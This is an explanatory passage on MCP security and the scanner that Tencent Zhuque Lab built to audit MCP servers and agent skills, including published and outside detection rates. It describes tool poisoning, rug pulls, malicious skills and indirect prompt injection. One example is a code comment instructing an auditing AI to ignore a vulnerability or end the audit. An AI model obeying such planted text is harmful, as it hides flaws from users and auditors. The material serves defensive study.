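The first and fourth rows are hard to reconcile. An ida-pro-mcp server open to the internet without a login would comply with the authorization page, but would hardly meet the tools page's requirement for proper access controls. The rule about start-up commands forbids shortening them. WhatsApp users lacked this kind of protection when the stolen chats ran off the edge of the window, but the rule applies only to installation. For ordinary calls, showing the inputs to the user is only recommended.

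The overview page in the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and a later draft keeps the wording. But this "must" is in lower case, and the specification treats such words as binding only when they are capitalized. The page adds that the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles and recommends that developers build consent into their applications. Tencent's complaint in spring 2025 that many safeguards were not mandatory therefore still largely holds.

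The July revision tightened the login process. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must now check that a login response comes from the service it contacted, whenever the response identifies its sender, and must not reuse one service's credentials with another. These rules fix flaws in authentication, but they do not stop injected instructions that reach an agent after login. The revision also forbids servers to change their tool list as a side effect of other requests, but an attacker planning a rug pull has no reason to comply.

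Its largest change is that MCP no longer keeps sessions. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to send back each time, and developers have to secure it. If the server treats the identifier as proof of identity, anyone who obtains or guesses it can use the basket. The security guide forbids this and recommends tying each identifier to a logged-in user. An injected instruction might also get the model to reveal the identifier, since the model can see it. Maxim Zavodchik of the security company Akamai told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them.

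## How the lab's scanner audits a server, and how well it detects risks

### From risk lists to detection rules

Zhuque Lab turned the nine MCP risks on its May 2025 project page into rules that a language model applies to a server's code. Yang and colleagues list ten such rules in the June 2026 technical report, one for agent skills and nine that roughly match the nine risks. Tool poisoning, tool shadowing and the rug pull kept their names, but the lab changed their definitions. The table pairs the other six based on their descriptions.

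| Risk in May 2025 | Rule in June 2026 | What the model looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Command execution | Command injection | Network input that reaches a function for running commands |
| Weak authentication | Authentication bypass | Built-in passwords and faulty login or session checks |
| Insecure key storage | Hardcoded secrets | Real keys that an outsider could get over the network |
| Data exfiltration | Credential theft | Access to secrets combined with a way to send them out |
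| Package name squatting | Tool-name confusion | Tools that imitate the names of well-known ones |
| Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Outside text that goes into a prompt without separation |

Some rules are narrower than the risks they come from. For example, the data exfiltration risk included any user data that a server sends elsewhere, but the credential theft rule that came from it covers only secrets such as passwords and keys.

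Tencent stores the MCP rules as separate files in the code repository so that outside developers can contribute more rules. By June 2026, the scanner covered 14 risk categories across MCP servers and skills. Release 4.5.1 added four more MCP rules at the end of July, according to Suphi Cankurt's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026), a profile of the tool.

Tencent Zhuque Lab invited marketplaces to audit servers before listing them. This protects everyone who later installs a server, few of whom would run an audit themselves. The lab also recommends the scanner to individual users, who can submit a server's source code or a link to a running server. Marketplaces can automate their audits because A.I.G also accepts jobs from other programs. But an audit covers only the version scanned, so a marketplace would have to scan every update as well.

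### The static audit

A.I.G's MCP scanner has a language model read the server's code. A.I.G checks infrastructure against a database of known vulnerabilities, but that doesn't help with a new MCP server whose flaws nobody has recorded yet. The lab wrote software that gives a general-purpose model its tools, instructions and limits, rather than training a model for the task, and users can choose which model to use.

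A static audit examines a server's source code without running it. For the website-checking tool that pastes an address into a command line, the audit would go roughly like this:

1. **Information collection.** The model works out what the project does and notes that one tool takes a website address.
2. **Code audit.** The model searches for functions that run system commands, finds one and traces the address from the tool's input to the command. Nothing checks the address on the way, so the model records a possible command injection.
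3. **Review.** The model re-examines the finding and looks for reasons to discard it, such as a check in another file. If the finding survives, the scanner reports it with the evidence, a severity rating and a suggested fix.

Within each stage, the model chooses a file to read or a pattern to search for, then uses the result to choose its next step, up to a fixed number of rounds. A large project doesn't fit into the model's context, so the scanner summarizes older parts of the history and keeps only the latest steps word for word. This makes large audits possible, but a summary could leave out the detail that links an input in one file to a dangerous command in another.

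How much the review helps probably depends on which model does it. Oliveira and Fiser built a different AI auditor, whose first pass flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed obvious errors but kept just over 15,000. They then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent using another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 438, or 19%. The reviewers may also have had different instructions, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap. The result is still a good reason to use A.I.G's option to assign different models to different tasks.

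### Rules written in plain language

Yang and colleagues call their method "Prompt-as-Rule". Each rule is written in ordinary language and defines a vulnerability, describes code that suggests it, and lists cases the model must not report. For example, the rule for hard-coded keys concerns real keys, so a placeholder in a sample settings file should not count.

A rule of this kind can check for things that a text search can't, such as whether a tool's description matches what its code does. But a model may apply the same rule differently on different runs, while a text search gives the same answer every time. Exclusions take up a large part of each rule because models tend to report too much, which Yang and colleagues call the dominant failure of AI auditors.

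Results from another MCP scanner suggest that this kind of reading is needed for flaws that depend on what a program later does with a value, such as whether a piece of text ever reaches a command line. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), researchers labelled 414 items by hand and found that 56% of the scanner's alarms were right. For these flaws, only 17% to 24% were right, compared with 79% to 93% for flaws with a simple signature in the text, such as a dependency with no fixed version. A.I.G uses a language model to trace what happens to these values, but the study did not establish whether a model does this better.

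### The dynamic audit

A dynamic audit tests a running server by reading its tool descriptions and calling its tools. The scanner connects as an ordinary client would, so it sees each tool's name, description and input schema but none of the code. The audit has four stages:

1. **Information collection.** The scanner asks the server for its tools, prompts and other resources.
2. **Malicious-behaviour tests.** The model looks for abuses specific to MCP, such as instructions hidden in a description.
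3. **Vulnerability tests.** The model looks for ordinary flaws, such as SQL injection.
4. **Review.** The model checks the suspected threats, each of which has a confidence score and an estimate of its impact, and puts them into the same format as the results of a static audit.

For each type of threat, the model picks out the tools that look dangerous, writes several test inputs and calls the tools with them. It then judges a record that contains its own attacks, so the lab's principle is to "analyze the result, not the input". For example, if the scanner sends a database tool a name with an always-true condition attached, only a response containing everyone's records would be evidence of a vulnerability. A response that repeats the input is not evidence, and the model gives less weight to a leak of test or demonstration data.

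Tool poisoning is an exception because the attack is in the tool's description, so the scanner can find it without the source code and, in principle, without calling the tool.

Judging by responses should prevent many false alarms, but it detects harm only when the harm is visible in the response. The weather tool that turns malicious after three calls could pass even if the scanner called it a fourth time, as long as it stole the files silently and still returned a normal-looking forecast. This limit is an inference from the design, but it suggests that a marketplace should ask for source code and not rely on a dynamic audit alone.

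### The remote-attack rule

Under all the static rules, the model should also report only flaws that an attacker can trigger remotely, and discard or downgrade the others. For example, it should discard a flaw where a command is built from arguments that someone types when starting the program, because a person who can type those arguments can usually run commands on the machine anyway. Leaving out such cases removes a lot of noise.

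It also directs attention to servers on the open internet. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 publicly reachable MCP servers, most of which lacked OAuth credentials.

However, the rule may hide real flaws in servers that run on the user's own machine. This is an inference from its wording, not a measured result. If the website-checking tool runs on a laptop and accepts no outside connections, the auditing model could reasonably classify it as unreachable by a remote attacker. But the user's agent can still copy an attacker's text from a web page into the tool.

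A.I.G reports this flaw only if the model treats the tool's arguments as network input. A safer rule would be to treat every tool argument as possibly written by an attacker, wherever the server runs.

A malicious local server can do harm without a remote trigger or a network connection. For example, a tool can delete the user's files as soon as the agent calls it. The static rules mention backdoors and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency only in the rule for skills, which applies when the project contains a skill's instruction file. For an ordinary MCP server, the model would have to classify such code under another rule, perhaps the part of the tool poisoning rule that covers stealthy logic.

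### Protecting the scanner

An AI auditor reads text that an attacker may have written, so it is exposed to indirect prompt injection. The attacker could use a code comment or a tool's response to instruct the model to ignore a vulnerability or declare the audit finished.

The lab defends the scanner against prompt injection in two ways. First, the scanner instructs the model to treat files and tool responses as data, not instructions, and to watch for encoded or invisible text. Second, the software prevents a tool's response from adding a task or ending the audit, and the tool for reading files refuses any path outside the project. Tencent lists a release that hardened the scanning agents against injection under 21 May 2026, months after the lab's September 2025 survey.

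Yang and colleagues give no figures for how well these defences work. The limits in the software are the stronger of the two because they hold even if an attacker misleads the model, but they do not stop a comment from leading the model to treat a dangerous function as harmless. The static auditor also has a tool for running shell commands, and unless that tool has a similar limit, a manipulated model could use it to read files outside the project.

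A.I.G has no login by default, even though weak authentication is one of the nine risks its scanner looks for. Tencent says on its repository page that the platform "currently lacks an authentication mechanism", describes it as a tool for internal use and clearly warns against putting it on a public network. Cankurt repeated the warning in a profile updated on 6 November 2026, although the latest release it lists is 4.5.1, from July. The tool can be safe on a private network, but if its owner exposes it, a stranger could presumably start scans at the owner's expense and read reports of unfixed vulnerabilities.

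### Outside tests

Yang and colleagues give no detection rates for the MCP audit, but other researchers have measured them. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that A.I.G, running on GPT-4o, detected 63 of 110 malicious servers across eleven categories of attack. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that A.I.G missed about 59% of standalone malicious tools and 63% of those embedded in real tools, and wrongly flagged about 38% of harmless repositories.

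A.I.G's results depend on the model a user chooses, and the lab often changes the scanner's rules, so a current version could do better or worse. But A.I.G missed around half of the malicious servers, so a marketplace would need other checks too.

The largest study of MCP scanners, published in July 2026, shows that unreliable alarms are a wider problem. Chen and colleagues wanted to test scanners on running servers, which are hard to find in large numbers because most public projects are just code. They built a system of AI agents that installs a project, then diagnoses and fixes errors until the server answers real MCP requests. The resulting collection, MCPZoo, contains 64,611 different servers, of which more than 37,288 support dynamic analysis.

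Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and results were inconsistent between scanners. A marketplace that relied on these results to decide what to list would have to reject almost every server. The study's abstract does not name the scanners, so it is unconfirmed whether A.I.G was among them.

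### Agent skills and the cost of false alarms

In 2026 the lab extended the scanner to agent skills, where an attacker can hide something harmful in the instructions, scripts or settings. The scanner first indexes the package and searches it for warning signs, such as a script that reads stored passwords. It treats these only as clues, and a language model then compares what the skill does with what it is supposed to do. This is because the same action, such as reading a file of passwords, may be legitimate in a skill that manages settings but suspicious in a calculator.

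The scanner never runs the skill. It also checks download addresses and files against Tencent's threat intelligence and classifies each skill as normal, suspicious or malicious.

Yang and colleagues do publish detection rates for this part of the scanner, based on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark of 5,520 cases that the lab produced with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the scanner found 99.74% of the malicious skills (its recall) and wrongly flagged 6.63% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

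The lab thus helped write the test that its scanner passed. It also collects the scanner's mistakes and uses them to improve the rules. This is sensible, but it can make the scanner do better on a familiar test than on a new one. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested other detectors on skills from sources kept out of training. Cisco's scanner found 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found 95.6% of the malicious skills and flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. A.I.G's published rates are far better than either. Running it on the same skills would show how much of the difference comes from the scanner and how much from the test.

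Even if the published rates hold everywhere, most of a marketplace's alarms could be false. Suppose a marketplace scans 10,000 skills and 200 of them, or 2%, are malicious. The 2% is an assumption made for this example. The scanner finds about 199 of the 200 malicious skills, but it also flags 6.63% of the 9,800 harmless ones, which is about 650. The share of alarms that are right is

199 / (199 + 650) ≈ 23%.

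In the benchmark itself, 97.25% of the alarms were right. This share is higher because malicious skills are much more common there, which leaves fewer harmless skills to trigger false alarms. The published rates fit a test with 390 malicious and 166 harmless skills, so about 70% were malicious.

The choice of model also matters a great deal. The table repeats the calculation for three of the nine models in the lab's results.

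| Model | Malicious skills found, of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 199 | 650 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 193 | 118 | 62% |
| GPT 5.5 | 198 | 1,830 | 10% |

The lab ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first and Gemini 3.5 Flash third on a score that combines recall with the share of benchmark alarms that were correct. Gemini might better suit a marketplace with few malicious skills, since it raises over 500 fewer false alarms than Claude and misses only about six more malicious skills.

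If only 0.5% of the skills were malicious, 7% of the alarms with Claude would be correct. With Claude's benchmark rates and the assumed 2% share of malicious skills, scanning 50,000 skills, roughly as many as Tencent Zhuque Lab scanned on ClawHub, would produce about 3,250 false alarms for people to check.
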